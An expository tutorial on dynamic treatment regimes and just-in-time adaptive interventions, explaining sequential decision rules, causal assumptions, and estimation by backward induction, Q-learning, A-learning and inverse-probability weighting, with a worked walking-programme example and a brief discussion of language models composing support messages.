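# Dynamic treatment regimes and just-in-time adaptive interventions: sequential decision rules for behavioural support, and what language models change

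## What a sequential decision rule for behavioural support is

A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of decision rules for treating a person over time. Each rule takes the information collected about the person so far, including earlier treatments, and returns the next treatment. The idea comes from the care of chronic illness, where doctors usually make a series of decisions as drugs stop working, doses go up, and some patients improve enough to need less. Clinical researchers also call it an adaptive intervention or an adaptive treatment strategy. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from rewards, it is called a policy.

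Behavioural support, such as help with walking more or giving up smoking, can also follow such rules. When the support adapts to a person's changing state in daily life, usually through a phone, researchers call it a just-in-time adaptive intervention, or JITAI. In *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing experimental designs, Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter (2022) distinguish slow from fast adaptation by how quickly the condition that the support addresses changes. Their example of slow adaptation is a programme for quitting tobacco that increases support after two weeks for people who still smoke. In their example of fast adaptation, a programme checks on a quitter four times a day and sends a coping suggestion if the person reports a strong urge to smoke and is not driving.

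For most of the field's history, people wrote both the rules and the messages in advance. Since about 2023, researchers have also let language models choose the support, write it, or both.

### A walking programme

Suppose a programme helps inactive adults walk more. Every eight weeks, its staff review each participant and choose between text messages and human coaching. Text messages cost almost nothing, while coaching takes staff time. Between reviews, a phone app decides several times a day whether to send the participant a prompt (a short notification suggesting a walk).

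A decision point is a moment at which the system may choose an intervention. The eight-week review is one, and so is each moment in the day when the app might send a prompt. Whoever designs the system has to choose these moments. The team behind HeartSteps, a research project that built such an app for sedentary adults, first planned a decision point for every waking minute but settled on five a day (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021, *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*). Earlier data from employed people had shown that step counts varied most around the two commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner, so suggestions at those times had the most room to change how much people walked.

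The history is everything recorded about a person up to a decision point, including step counts, places, answers to questions, every earlier message and what the person did after it. A rule normally ignores most of the history, and the part it uses is the tailoring variable. Dziak and Nahum-Shani (2025), in *Constructing Evidence-Based Tailoring Variables for Adaptive Interventions*, ask for four things: the quantity to measure, when to measure it, when to act on it, and the cutoff that separates one course of action from another. "Low step count" is therefore not specific enough to be a tailoring variable. In the walking programme, the variable might be the average daily steps over the most recent fortnight, which staff look at during the eight-week review and compare with a threshold they fixed beforehand.

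An intervention option is anything the system may do at a decision point, including nothing. In HeartSteps, the app always did nothing when the phone's sensors suggested that the person was driving.

A decision rule is a function from the history to an intervention option, or to probabilities over the options. At the review, the rule could be to offer coaching if a participant on text messages has stayed below the threshold, and otherwise to carry on. At mid-afternoon, it could be to send a prompt if the person has been sitting for an hour, is not driving and has had no prompt since the morning. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, define a dynamic treatment regime as the sequence of rules for all the decision points. The optimal regime is, roughly, the one that would give the best average result if everybody followed it.

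What counts as "best" depends on the outcome, and here there are two. The proximal outcome is the short-term result an intervention aims at, such as the steps a person takes soon after a prompt. The distal outcome is the long-term result it is meant to serve, here how much the person walks by the end of the programme. The HeartSteps team measured the proximal outcome by counting steps over 30 minutes. They thought that 5 or 15 minutes would give people too little time to act, and that over an hour other walking would obscure the effect of the smallest suggestions.

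The assumption that the proximal outcome leads to the distal one can fail. Qian and colleagues give the example of a person who walks in response to a suggestion but then walks less at other times, so the prompt improves the proximal outcome without improving the distal one.

### Why not give everyone the same thing

A simpler programme would find out which option works better on average and give it to everyone permanently. This would ignore two possibilities that Wang and Tom identify: a treatment with a negligible average effect may still help some subgroup a good deal, and its effect on the same person may change as that person changes.

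A small Brazilian trial suggests that people respond differently to the same support. Simoes, Proença and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Using a Smartphone App Combined With Behavior Change Techniques*, gave one group of adults a step-counting app with weekly tailored messages, and another group the same plus game features such as rankings and virtual badges. After six weeks, the researchers fitted a line to each person's step counts and classed those with a rising line as responders. There were 10 responders among the 16 people without the game features and 7 among the 15 with them. The other 6 and 8 people were not classed as responders, although everyone within a group had received the same kind of support. The groups were tiny, though, and some lines will rise or fall by chance.

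There is better evidence that the effect of support fades. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that in the 42-day HeartSteps trial, walking suggestions no longer had a detectable effect by day 29. With 37 participants, the trial could have missed a small remaining effect. *Randomized trial of two artificial intelligence coaching interventions to increase physical activity* reports a similar pattern among cancer survivors. Those who received automated text messages reached 10,000 steps on 41% of days over the four-week trial, but on 34% of days in the last week. Those with an AI coach called MyCoach reached that target on 61% of days overall and 58% in the last week. Some kinds of support apparently lose their effect faster than others, at least over a month.

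A participant's physical capacity can change as well as their boredom. *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life* points out that this capacity may improve during an activity programme, which alters how well the programme works. A short walk that took effort in the first week may do little for the same person two months later, and the app should by then suggest something harder.

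An adaptive programme does not necessarily work better than a fixed one. If coaching helped everyone more than text messages did, and cost no more, the right rule would be to coach everyone, and tailoring would only make results worse. Leaving costs aside, adaptation helps when different people, or the same people at different times, do better under different options, and when their history contains information that distinguishes these cases. Cost can also be a reason to adapt, because a programme that can afford only a few coaches may want to reserve them for the participants who would gain most, even if everyone would gain a little.

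### Choices that interact

An early choice changes the state the person is in at the next decision point. The programme therefore cannot treat each decision point as a separate problem and always choose whatever works best at that moment.

Suppose a participant starts with text messages, finds them dull and stops opening the app. At the review, staff switch the participant to coaching, but by then the participant no longer answers the phone. If coaching had come first, the participant might have learned to plan walks around the working day and later needed only a few text messages to keep the habit going. Comparing the two options only on steps at week eight would miss this, because part of the value of starting with coaching depends on how well the cheaper text messages work afterwards.

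Waiting can also mean that help comes too late. Dziak and Nahum-Shani discuss a programme for reducing cannabis use that begins with an app and later adds coaching for people who hardly use it. App use in week four will probably predict the final result better than app use in week two, because it is measured closer to the end. A researcher who chooses when to decide based only on prediction will therefore tend to decide late, when the people who needed coaching may already have disengaged.

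The interaction is more direct with prompts, since every prompt interrupts someone. According to Qian and colleagues, people may find the interruptions a burden and give up on the app, or get used to them and stop noticing. HeartSteps participants could switch off activity notifications for one, two, four or eight hours, during which the app could not reach them. In the walking programme, one prompt too many at lunch may lead someone to switch off notifications for the whole afternoon, including the moment when a prompt would have worked. A rule based only on effects in the next half hour cannot account for that loss, so it will tend to send too many prompts.

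It is hard to tell how many prompts are too many. The HeartSteps team wanted people to see about two suggestions a day. In pilot testing, people missed roughly one a day because their phones were in bags or coat pockets, so the team raised the average number sent to three a day.

### What would have happened otherwise

At the first review, a participant can get either coaching or text messages. She would be walking some number of steps at the end of the programme if she got coaching, and possibly a different number if she got text messages. Statisticians call these two numbers her potential outcomes. The effect of coaching on her, compared with text messages, is the difference between them. Nobody can observe this difference, because she gets only one option and so only one of the outcomes occurs.

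The number of potential outcomes grows with the number of decision points. Two reviews with two options each make four possible sequences, so each person has four potential final outcomes. Her state at the second review also has two possible versions, one for each option at the first, so Wang and Tom count such intermediate states as potential outcomes too. HeartSteps had five decision points a day for 42 days, or 210 in total. Even if the only options are sending and not sending, that allows more than 10^63 sequences, too many for any trial to test them all.

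Predicting who will do badly does not identify who would benefit most from extra help, as Dziak and Nahum-Shani explain. Records of people who had only the app can show that those who rarely used it ended up with worse results, but not what coaching would have done for them, since none of them received any. In the walking programme, a participant whose step count has dropped sharply may have a bad knee, which coaching will not fix, while someone who is doing moderately well might gain far more from a coach.

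Prediction also cannot determine where the cutoff should be, because the same records and predictive accuracy are compatible with either a generous cutoff or a strict one. If the extra help works very well and burdens no one, it makes sense to offer it generously and accept that some people did not need it. If it helps only slightly and takes hours of everybody's time, the cutoff should be strict.

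In records from ordinary practice, some people did get coaching, but staff probably sent the coaches to the participants who were struggling most. Those participants then walk less than the others at the end, so coaching looks harmful even if it helped every one of them.

Randomisation deals with this. If a coin toss decides who gets coaching, the coached and uncoached groups are alike on average, even in things the researchers didn't record, such as motivation or sore knees. A difference in average steps that is too large for chance must then come from the coaching. The same method works within a single person's day. If the app randomly decides at every decision point whether to send a prompt, then over many decisions the afternoons with a prompt resemble the afternoons without one, and researchers can compare the steps that followed.

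The answer is always an average, over everybody or over people in a particular state, and each individual's missing outcome remains unknown. Randomisation also doesn't help with options that had no chance of being assigned. If a programme has always coached people below a threshold and nobody above it, its records contain no data on the effect of coaching people just above it. Positivity is the condition that rules this out, by requiring that every option a rule might choose had a real chance of being given.

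### Language models and agents

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and that its developers have then trained further to follow instructions. It takes in text and produces text. Most such systems pick each next word partly at random, so the same input can lead to different messages on different days. A language-model agent is a language model that can call tools, keep a memory and take several steps before it acts. In the walking programme an agent could fetch the day's step count and the weather forecast, look up its notes on last week's exchange, and then write to the participant or decide to leave her alone. (Engineers also use the word "prompt" for the text that goes into a language model, which has nothing to do with the prompts that the walking app sends.)

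Replacing a rule with such an agent takes little programming. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes an exercise in which students take a simulation where three rule-based planners assign medical cases to diagnostic pathways, and replace the planners with a single agent that reads a description of the case and decides without hard-coded rules. The exercise also describes problems to expect, including answers that the rest of the program cannot read and choices that disagree with the known correct label.

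Language models are attractive for behavioural support because messages from a fixed set of templates repeat themselves, and people tire of them. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study comparing a language model with an older kind of learning algorithm, argues that one model could in principle choose the behaviour change technique (the active ingredient of the support, such as self-monitoring) and write the message in the same step. But nobody can fully trace why the model chose that technique or that wording, which makes it hard to use where health regulators have a say.

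A more cautious design separates choosing the type of message from writing it. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), a learning algorithm picks the type from a short list, and a language model only writes the wording. Participants rated messages about the benefits of activity higher on average than messages about the harms of inactivity, even though the model had personalised the language of both. Ratings don't measure physical activity, but this result suggests that the type of message still matters when the writing is good.

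HeartSteps also separated the decision to send a suggestion from the content of the suggestion. The weather and the person's location affected only the text, and whether to send it was decided separately, with a known probability. When a single model both makes the decision and writes the message, "send a prompt" covers anything the model might compose, so there is no fixed list of options to randomise among. What do participants gain when a model that composes its own support replaces a written-out rule, and how much of what researchers could establish about the rule is lost?

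## The theory of optimal regimes, 1986 to 2004

The statistical theory of treatment regimes grew out of the problem of estimating how much harm workplace exposures cause. Workers who fall ill tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, so those with the longest exposure are the ones who stayed healthy enough to keep working. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker survivor effect. In *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, Robins (1986) showed that the standard analyses, which relate death rates at each age to total exposure up to that age, may underestimate the harm whether or not they adjust for employment status.

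Without adjustment, the lightly exposed group includes many people who left because they were ill, so heavy exposure looks safer than it is. Adjusting means comparing only workers with the same employment status. But if the exposure made some people ill enough to leave, employment status is partly a result of the exposure, and holding it fixed removes some of the harm the researchers are trying to measure. Similarly, in the walking programme, a participant's early response to text messages influences whether staff add coaching, and it is also a result of the messages.

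Robins treated the records as if they came from a randomised trial in which researchers had assigned each worker to a protocol for the whole period, but the assignments had then been erased from the file. He showed how to calculate the death rate under each protocol from the remaining data. When he reanalysed data on copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, he found that arsenic increased deaths overall and deaths from lung cancer, effects that standard methods had failed to detect.

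This let researchers compare protocols that had already been proposed. Methods for finding the best one came later, mainly in two works from 2003 and 2004.

### Histories, rules and values

Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, took her motivating example from Fast Track, a trial of a programme to prevent conduct disorders and drug use in children. Each semester, a counsellor filled in a six-item questionnaire about how well the family was functioning, where a low score meant greater need. Families with a score of 8 or less got 16 home visits in the following semester, those with 9 to 16 got 8 visits, and the rest got 4. The team did not want to give everyone 16 visits, because they thought too many might make families dependent, stigmatise them or drive them out of the programme. They had very little guidance on choosing such a rule, and Murphy wanted to provide a quantitative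 method.

Her framework has decision points numbered from 1 to K. Let L_j be the new information recorded just before decision point j, and A_j the intervention option the person then gets. The history H_j is L_1, A_1, L_2, A_2 and so on up to L_j, without A_j, which has not yet been chosen. The rule d_j takes H_j and returns an option, and the regime d is the sequence of rules d_1 to d_K. The Fast Track rule used only the latest score in the history.

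Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2014), in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, let the permitted options depend on a patient's history, since a treatment may be unethical or impossible for some patients, or a health service may want to reserve expensive treatments for serious cases. The permitted options determine the class of regimes that researchers compare.

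Let Y be the final outcome, on a scale where higher is better, and let Y(d) be the potential outcome that a person would have if regime d chose all her interventions. The value of the regime is

V(d) = E[Y(d)],

where E means the average over the population. An optimal regime is one whose value is at least as high as that of every other regime in the class. There can be several, because two options may tie at some decision point, and then it does not matter which of them the rule picks.

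Nobody observes Y(d) for people whose treatment departed from d. Robins's result, known as the G-computation formula, replaces it with averages that researchers can calculate from data. For two decision points, the formula is

V(d) = E[ E[ E[Y | H_2, A_2 = d_2(H_2)] | H_1, A_1 = d_1(H_1)] ].

The vertical bar means "among people with". The innermost part is the average final outcome among people who have the same history at the second decision point and get the option d would choose for them. The middle part averages these outcomes over the states people reach after getting the option d would choose at the first decision point. The outer part averages the results over people's starting states.

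The formula solves the problem of the smelter workers because it uses the intermediate state twice. At the second decision point, the state determines which people are comparable. In the middle average, the formula treats the state as a result of the first treatment and weights each possible state by the probability that the treatment produces it.

### The three assumptions

The formula is correct only if three assumptions hold: consistency, sequential randomisation and positivity.

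Consistency means that the outcome researchers observe for a person is her potential outcome under the treatment she received. It can fail when one label covers several treatments. If coaches phoned every week during the study but will phone once a month in the real programme, the study's figures for "coaching" describe a treatment that no future participant will get. When the treatment is whatever a language model writes, it is hard even to say what the label covers. Wang and Tom separately list a related assumption, that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Their example of a violation is vaccination against an infectious disease. In the walking programme, a participant with a coach might take a neighbour who gets only text messages along on walks, which would make text messages look more effective than they are.

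Sequential randomisation, also called no unmeasured confounding, means that among people with the same history, the option a person gets is unrelated to her potential outcomes. Researchers can guarantee this by randomising people at every decision point, as in the trials called SMARTs. With records from ordinary practice, they have to assume it. Schulte and colleagues point out that the records cannot confirm this assumption, because it depends on whether something important is missing from them.

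The assumption allows staff to give more treatment to people who need it more. Murphy, van der Laan and Robins (2001), in *Marginal mean models for dynamic regimes*, distinguish planned selection, which results from following a rule, from unplanned selection, which results from staff judgement. Planned selection does not mislead an analyst who has the score the rule used, but judgement may draw on facts that nobody recorded. Even an unmeasured trait can influence treatment harmlessly if it does so only through the recorded history. For example, a participant's low motivation is no problem if staff know of it only from her recorded step counts.

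Fast Track shows how hard this is to judge in practice. According to Murphy, staff may have used detailed summer interviews when they decided on home visits. In the discussion printed with her paper, the statistician Elja Arjas warned that an analysis without those interviews could be seriously confounded. He also had great difficulty seeing what her wording of the assumption would mean in a concrete study. He proposed requiring instead that staff chose treatments independently of any unrecorded facts that, if known, would change the prediction of a person's outcome. This version is no easier to test, but it makes researchers think about what staff might have known.

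Positivity requires that, for every history the regime can lead to, some people with that history received the option the regime would choose. Otherwise the formula has no outcomes to average. Murphy therefore searches only among regimes whose treatment patterns can occur in the data. Wang and Tom note that when such people are missing, a statistical model can sometimes extrapolate, for example from people with similar histories, but the result then depends on the model.

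Treatment probabilities close to zero are also a problem. A common way to estimate a regime's value is to weight each person who happened to follow it by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. Someone who had a 2% chance of receiving their treatment then counts as 50 people, and their result alone can shift the estimate. Si, Stephens and Moodie (2025), in *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, make such estimates more stable by also giving some weight to people who followed only part of the regime. They keep the added bias small, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

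### Working backwards

Under these assumptions an analyst can calculate the value of any single regime, but there are usually too many to compare one by one. With two options, five decision points and only ten distinguishable histories at each, there are 2^50 regimes, or about 10^15.

Backward induction, a method that the mathematician Richard Bellman set out in the 1950s, makes this comparison unnecessary. It starts at the last decision point, where there are no later choices to worry about. With two decision points, define

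Q_2(H_2, a) = E[Y | H_2, A_2 = a],

the average final outcome among people with history H_2 who got option a. (The Q stands for quality.) For each history, the best last rule picks the option with the highest Q_2. Call that highest figure V_2(H_2). It measures how good it is to have arrived at that history, given that the last choice will be the best one.

At the first decision point, V_2 takes the place of the final outcome:

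Q_1(H_1, a) = E[V_2(H_2) | H_1, A_1 = a].

Q_1 is the average outcome that people who started with option a would have reached if they had all got the best option at the second decision point. It usually differs from their average outcome in the data, because some of them got a poor second treatment. The best first rule picks the option with the highest Q_1, and the population average of this highest Q_1 is the value of the optimal regime. With more decision points, the same step repeats, so Q_j(H_j, a) = E[V_k(H_k) | H_j, A_j = a], where k = j + 1.

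Choosing the last rule first is safe because that rule can depend on everything that happened before it. Replacing a regime's last rule with one that picks the best option for each history cannot lower the average outcome, whatever the earlier rules are. Some optimal regime must therefore end with this rule, and the same argument then applies to the decision point before it.

Bellman's method requires knowing how likely each state is after each treatment. Murphy dealt with the case where researchers have only data. The averages above are over people who happened to get option a, but the decision-maker wants to know the average if the programme gave a to everyone with that history. Sequential randomisation makes the two averages equal. Murphy proved that backward induction on the observed averages finds the highest value that the G-computation formula gives for any regime the data can support.

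### Text messages or coaching first?

In the walking programme, let the outcome be active minutes per week at the end of the programme. Participants start with either text messages or coaching, and at the eight-week review staff class each participant as a responder or a non-responder. Responders continue with the same support. For non-responders, staff can either add the other kind of support or change nothing. Suppose the average results are as follows.

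| Start with | Share who respond | Responders, who continue | Non-responders, other support added | Non-responders, nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 40% | 120 | 60 | 40 |
| Coaching | 60% | 100 | 50 | 45 |

Coaching looks better at the review, since 60% of people have responded to it, compared with 40% for text messages. It also looks better at the end of the programme if staff never change anyone's support. In that case, people who start with text messages average 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 40 = 72 minutes, and people who start with coaching average 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 45 = 78 minutes.

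Backward induction begins with the review. Non-responders to text messages reach 60 minutes with coaching added and 40 without, so staff should add it. Non-responders to coaching reach 50 with text messages added and 45 without, so staff should add those as well. With these choices fixed, the two ways of starting compare like this:

Text messages first: 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 60 = 84

Coaching first: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80

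The optimal regime therefore starts with text messages and adds coaching for people who do not respond. Coaching is 6 minutes better as a first step, but the second step adds more after text messages. Adding coaching helps 60% of participants by 20 minutes each, which raises the overall average by 12 minutes. Adding text messages after coaching helps 40% by 5 minutes each, which raises the average by only 2. Overall, starting with text messages is 4 minutes better than starting with coaching.

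The result depends on how well the second step works. If adding coaching brought non-responders to 53 minutes instead of 60, starting with text messages would give 79.8 minutes, and starting with coaching would be slightly better.

Adjusting for early response would be a mistake here, for the reason Robins gave. Suppose half the participants start with coaching and half with text messages, and nobody's support changes later. Among responders, those with coaching do 20 minutes worse than those with text messages, and among non-responders they do 5 minutes better. Half of all participants are responders, so the adjusted comparison makes coaching look 7.5 minutes worse, when it is actually 6 minutes better. The adjustment removes the main benefit of coaching, which is that more people respond to it.

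Bad data about the second step can also lead to the wrong first step. Suppose half the non-responders to text messages have a sore knee that nobody recorded. Adding coaching raises them from 30 minutes to 50, and the others from 50 to 70. Staff notice the sore knees and coach 90% of the people who have one, but only 10% of the rest. The non-responders who got coaching then average 52 minutes, instead of the 60 they would average if all non-responders were coached. An analyst who uses the 52 calculates 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 52 = 79.2 for starting with text messages, and recommends coaching first.

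Backward induction also finds the best next treatment for people whose histories the optimal regime would never produce. For example, someone might join the programme after eight weeks of unsuccessful coaching elsewhere. The programme would not have started her with coaching, but the calculation still shows that she should now get text messages as well. Schulte and colleagues prove that people who arrive midway need no separate rules, as long as the programme has the same information about them and the assumptions also hold for their earlier care.

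Choosing an option requires only the differences between the Q-values, so a method can leave the rest of the outcome unmodelled. Murphy modelled the "regret" of each choice, which is how much lower the average outcome is than after the best choice, if all later choices are optimal. In the example, the regret of starting with coaching is 4 minutes, and the regret of adding nothing after text messages fail is 20 minutes. Robins (2004), in *Optimal Structural Nested Models for Optimal Sequential Decisions*, compared each option with a fixed reference, such as no treatment, rather than the best option. Moodie and colleagues later showed that Murphy's model is a special case of Robins's. Much of the later work fits regression models to the Q-values themselves.

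Murphy tried her method on simulated data about schoolchildren who, over ten periods, could get special education or tutoring. The best possible average score was 30. The regimes her method found averaged 29.27, while giving every child the same amount of tutoring throughout averaged 15.98. She had built the simulation so that the right amount of help depended strongly on the child's current state, so the gap does not show how much adaptation would help in a real school.

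### What "optimal" means

If the assumptions hold, an optimal regime produces the best average value of a specified outcome among a specified class of regimes in a specified population. Changing the outcome, class, population or assumptions can make a different regime optimal.

This could easily happen in the walking programme. If the programme could not afford to add coaching at the review, starting with text messages would give at most 72 minutes, and coaching would be the better start. If instead 70% of people in a town responded to coaching, with everything else the same, starting with coaching would give 85 minutes and would again be better.

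The choice of outcome matters just as much. Suppose the programme's funders care about how many people reach 90 minutes a week, and assume for simplicity that everyone matches their group's average. Coaching first gets 60% of participants to 90 minutes and text messages first gets 40%, so the same data now lead to the opposite recommendation.

No trial can show which of these outcomes is the right one, because the disagreement is about what the programme is for. Average minutes gives an extra ten minutes the same weight whether they go to a keen walker or to someone who hardly leaves the house. Under a 90-minute target, getting someone from 20 minutes to 80 doesn't count. Both measures leave out what the support costs and how much of people's time it takes. Researchers also have to choose between measuring the outcome at the end and measuring it over the whole period. Murphy suggests combining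 repeated measurements into a weighted average, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

An optimal regime can also be worse for a particular person than another regime. In the example, 60% of participants respond to coaching and 40% to text messages, so at least 20% would respond to coaching but not to text messages. If they do as well as the others in their groups, the optimal regime brings them to 60 minutes, while starting with coaching would have brought them to 100. Nobody can identify these people for certain, because each person starts with only one of the two treatments.

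If something recorded at the start, such as age, predicted who these people were, a better rule could use it. Schulte and colleagues define the optimal regime as the one with the best average outcome for every starting state, and therefore also overall. This works when the class of rules considered includes every rule based on a participant's history. Researchers often prefer a narrower class of simple rules, such as a single cutoff for everyone. The cutoff with the best overall average may then be bad for older participants.

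A doctor or coach may do better than the optimal regime by using information that nobody recorded. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that this can happen even when the regime comes from a large and perfectly executed randomised experiment. They propose regimes that leave decisions to people until it becomes better to switch to an algorithm. The best regime of this kind does at least as well as the people alone or the conventional optimal regime alone, because this class includes both. To find it, researchers need to know what the people would have chosen, but the paper's example, a back-pain trial with 630 patients, did not record what the physicians would have recommended.

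Finally, a regime selects treatment for each person separately. Arjas thought the pressing question in social programmes like Fast Track was how to share limited help among everyone who needs it, and that one cannot answer it from each individual's history alone. The optimal regime for the walking programme adds coaching for 60% of participants. If the coaches have time for only 30%, the regime does not specify which non-responders should get coaching.

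### Weaker assumptions

Since 2025, researchers have continued to look for ways to do without sequential randomisation when they have only ordinary records. One approach uses proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about an unrecorded factor. The method in Gao, Bai and Cui's *On Multiple Robustness of Proximal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) needs two kinds. The first is related to the choice of treatment and may affect the outcome only through that treatment. The second is related to the outcome, and the current treatment must not affect it. In their rheumatoid arthritis example, the outcome is the number of tender joints. The treatment proxy is a blood test that doctors consult before prescribing, and the outcome proxy is the patient's own overall rating, which doctors seldom use directly.

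The proxies must also contain enough information about the hidden factor to make up for its absence, and positivity must still hold. The method therefore replaces one assumption that the data cannot confirm with several others. This may be reasonable in a clinic where people know how doctors use the blood test, but it is hard to defend where nobody knows why staff chose as they did.

Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, calculate a range for a regime's value because the data may not determine it exactly. As an example with one decision, suppose that 30% of people in some state got coaching, and that 80% of those became active. With coaching, anywhere from none to all of the other 70% might have become active. So if everyone had got coaching, between 24% and 94% would have become active.

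Alvarez and Ferrando combine such ranges across decision points by backward induction, and prove that the resulting bounds are as narrow as their assumptions allow. If an option never occurs in some state, its range covers every possible result there. When the bounds of two regimes overlap, the data do not show which is better, and Alvarez and Ferrando suggest choosing the option with the best worst case. If there is no hidden factor and every option occurs in the data, the range shrinks to a single number and the method becomes ordinary backward induction.

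Their bounds assume the distribution of the data is known, so a small sample adds uncertainty that the bounds don't include. They also assume that a hidden factor directly affects only one treatment decision and the state that follows it. This could be true of a cold in the week of the review, but not of a lasting lack of motivation.

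## Learning regimes from trials and records, from 2003

So far, the average results in the walking example have been given. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from a trial with a few hundred participants or from records that staff kept for other reasons. The three main methods differ mostly in which modelling mistakes they tolerate.

### A trial that randomises twice

The best data come from a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, which randomises people again at later decision points, often according to their response. The statisticians Lavori and Dawson described such trials in 2000, and Murphy developed the design in 2005.

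Suppose the walking programme runs a SMART with 400 people, randomly assigning 200 to start with text messages and 200 to start with coaching. At the eight-week review, responders continue as before, and a coin toss decides whether each non-responder also gets the other kind of support. Suppose also that the results match the earlier averages exactly.

| Start with | At the review | Second step | People | Average minutes |
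|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | Responded | Continue | 80 | 120 |
| Text messages | Did not respond | Add coaching | 60 | 60 |
| Text messages | Did not respond | Add nothing | 60 | 40 |
| Coaching | Responded | Continue | 120 | 100 |
| Coaching | Did not respond | Add text messages | 40 | 50 |
| Coaching | Did not respond | Add nothing | 40 | 45 |

This trial contains four regimes, called its embedded regimes. One is to start with text messages and add coaching for non-responders. The trial never assigns anyone to a whole regime. Someone who responds to text messages counts towards both regimes that start with text messages, because both would have treated her the same way. Each of those two regimes therefore has data from 140 people: the 80 responders they share and 60 non-responders of its own.

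Besides sequential randomisation, the coin tosses guarantee positivity for the options in the trial.

### Q-learning

Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is backward induction with regression models in place of the true averages. For the last decision, let a be 1 if a non-responder gets the additional support and 0 if not, and write

Q_2(H_2, a) = m(H_2) + a × C(H_2).

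Here m is the expected outcome without the additional support, and the contrast C is how much the support adds to it. In the trial, m is 40 and C is 20 for people who started with text messages, and m is 45 and C is 5 for people who started with coaching. Both contrasts are positive, so the best last rule gives the additional support to all non-responders.

The next step replaces each non-responder's actual outcome with the predicted outcome under the best option. All 120 non-responders to text messages now count as 60 minutes, including the 60 people who got nothing extra and averaged 40. Responders had no second choice to make, so they keep their own results. The last regression compares these new outcomes by first treatment:

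Text messages first: (80 × 120 + 120 × 60) / 200 = 84

Coaching first: (120 × 100 + 80 × 50) / 200 = 80

In a real analysis, the contrast would usually depend on more of the history. Suppose the regression's estimated effect of adding coaching after text messages is 50 − 10s minutes, where s is the person's daily steps in thousands. For the average non-responder, who walks 3,000 steps, the effect is still 20 minutes. It is negative for someone who walks more than 5,000 steps, so the regression also gives a cutoff of 5,000 steps, below which coaching should be added.

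It has also made the first stage harder to model, because the predicted best outcome is now m plus the larger of 50 − 10s and zero. This has a kink at 5,000 steps, so straight lines cannot describe the first stage even if they describe the second perfectly. Schulte and colleagues show that the true first-stage formula is highly nonlinear even in a simple case. Analysts commonly fit straight lines anyway, and with more decision points the error affects more of the earlier stages. More flexible regression methods fit better, but clinicians may refuse to follow a rule they can't read. Schulte and colleagues suggest fitting a simple decision tree to the flexible model's predictions, so that clinicians can at least check whether the reasons make sense.

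### A-learning

A-learning (the A stands for "advantage") models C carefully and m roughly or not at all, because the choice of option depends only on C. Murphy's regrets and Robins's comparisons with a reference treatment are both versions of it.

The idea is to guess the benefit of coaching, say 20 minutes, and subtract it from the final result of everyone who got coaching. If the guess is right, coached and uncoached people with the same history will now have the same average. If it is too low, the coached people will still be ahead. In its simplest form, A-learning looks for the contrast that solves

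Σ (A − π(H)) × (Y − A × C(H) − θ(H)) = 0,

where the sum is over people, π(H) is the probability of coaching given the history, and θ(H) is a rough prediction of the outcome without coaching.

If π is correct, A − π(H) averages zero among people with the same history, so errors in θ(H) cancel out on average. If π is wrong but θ is correct, the second bracket averages zero instead. As long as C has the right form, the estimate is therefore sound in large samples if either model is correct, a property called double robustness. In a SMART, π is known because the researchers chose it.

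Q-learning has no such protection. If staff mostly coach people with low step counts, and the relation between steps and later activity is curved, a straight line will fit badly at the low counts where most of the coached people are. Part of that misfit then ends up in the estimated effect of coaching.

Wang and Tom simulated this problem with HIV patients, who were more likely to be treated when they had few CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The best rule was to treat below a count of 250 at the first decision and below 360 at the second. Q-learning and A-learning both fitted a straight line to a relationship that was actually curved. With 1,000 patients, Q-learning estimated the cutoffs at 199 and 319 on average. A-learning, which had the right model of who got treated, estimated them at 249 and 359. Q-learning still made both decisions correctly for 92% of patients, compared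 with 98% for A-learning. Its errors barely worsened the average outcome, because treatment makes little difference to people near the cutoff.

A-learning's robustness comes with less precise estimates when the models are correct. In simulations of this case by Schulte and colleagues, with 200 patients, its mean squared error in estimating how the treatment effect varied between patients was 2.74 times Q-learning's. The resulting regimes were still almost equally good, reaching 95% and 97% of the best possible value. When the outcome model was badly wrong, Q-learning's regime did about 10% worse than A-learning's. Certain linear versions of the two methods give identical answers if everyone has the same chance of each option, as in a simple SMART, so the choice between them matters most for records from ordinary practice.

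### Weighting the people who followed the regime

The third approach needs no model of the outcome. It averages the results of the people whose treatment agreed with a given regime. For the regime that starts with text messages and adds coaching for non-responders, these are the 80 responders and the 60 non-responders who got coaching. Their plain average of 94 minutes is too high because the second coin toss excluded half of the non-responders and none of the responders.

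The remedy is to count each person as one divided by the probability of the treatments she received. A responder needed one coin toss to go the right way, which has a probability of 1/2, so she counts as 2 people. A non-responder needed two, with a probability of 1/4, so she counts as 4:

(80 × 2 × 120 + 60 × 4 × 60) / (80 × 2 + 60 × 4) = 33,600 / 400 = 84

The weights add up to 400, so these 140 people represent the whole trial. The same calculation gives 72, 80 and 78 minutes for the other three regimes, the same values as before.

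This is inverse-probability weighting. In general, the estimated value of a regime is

V(d) = Σ w × Y / Σ w,

where w is zero for anyone who departed from the regime, and otherwise one divided by the product of the probabilities at each decision point. Some versions divide by the number of people instead of the total weight, which works less well when the coin tosses come out unevenly. If 66 of the 120 non-responders had got coaching, dividing by 400 would give 87.6 minutes, while dividing by the total weight of 424 would give 82.6.

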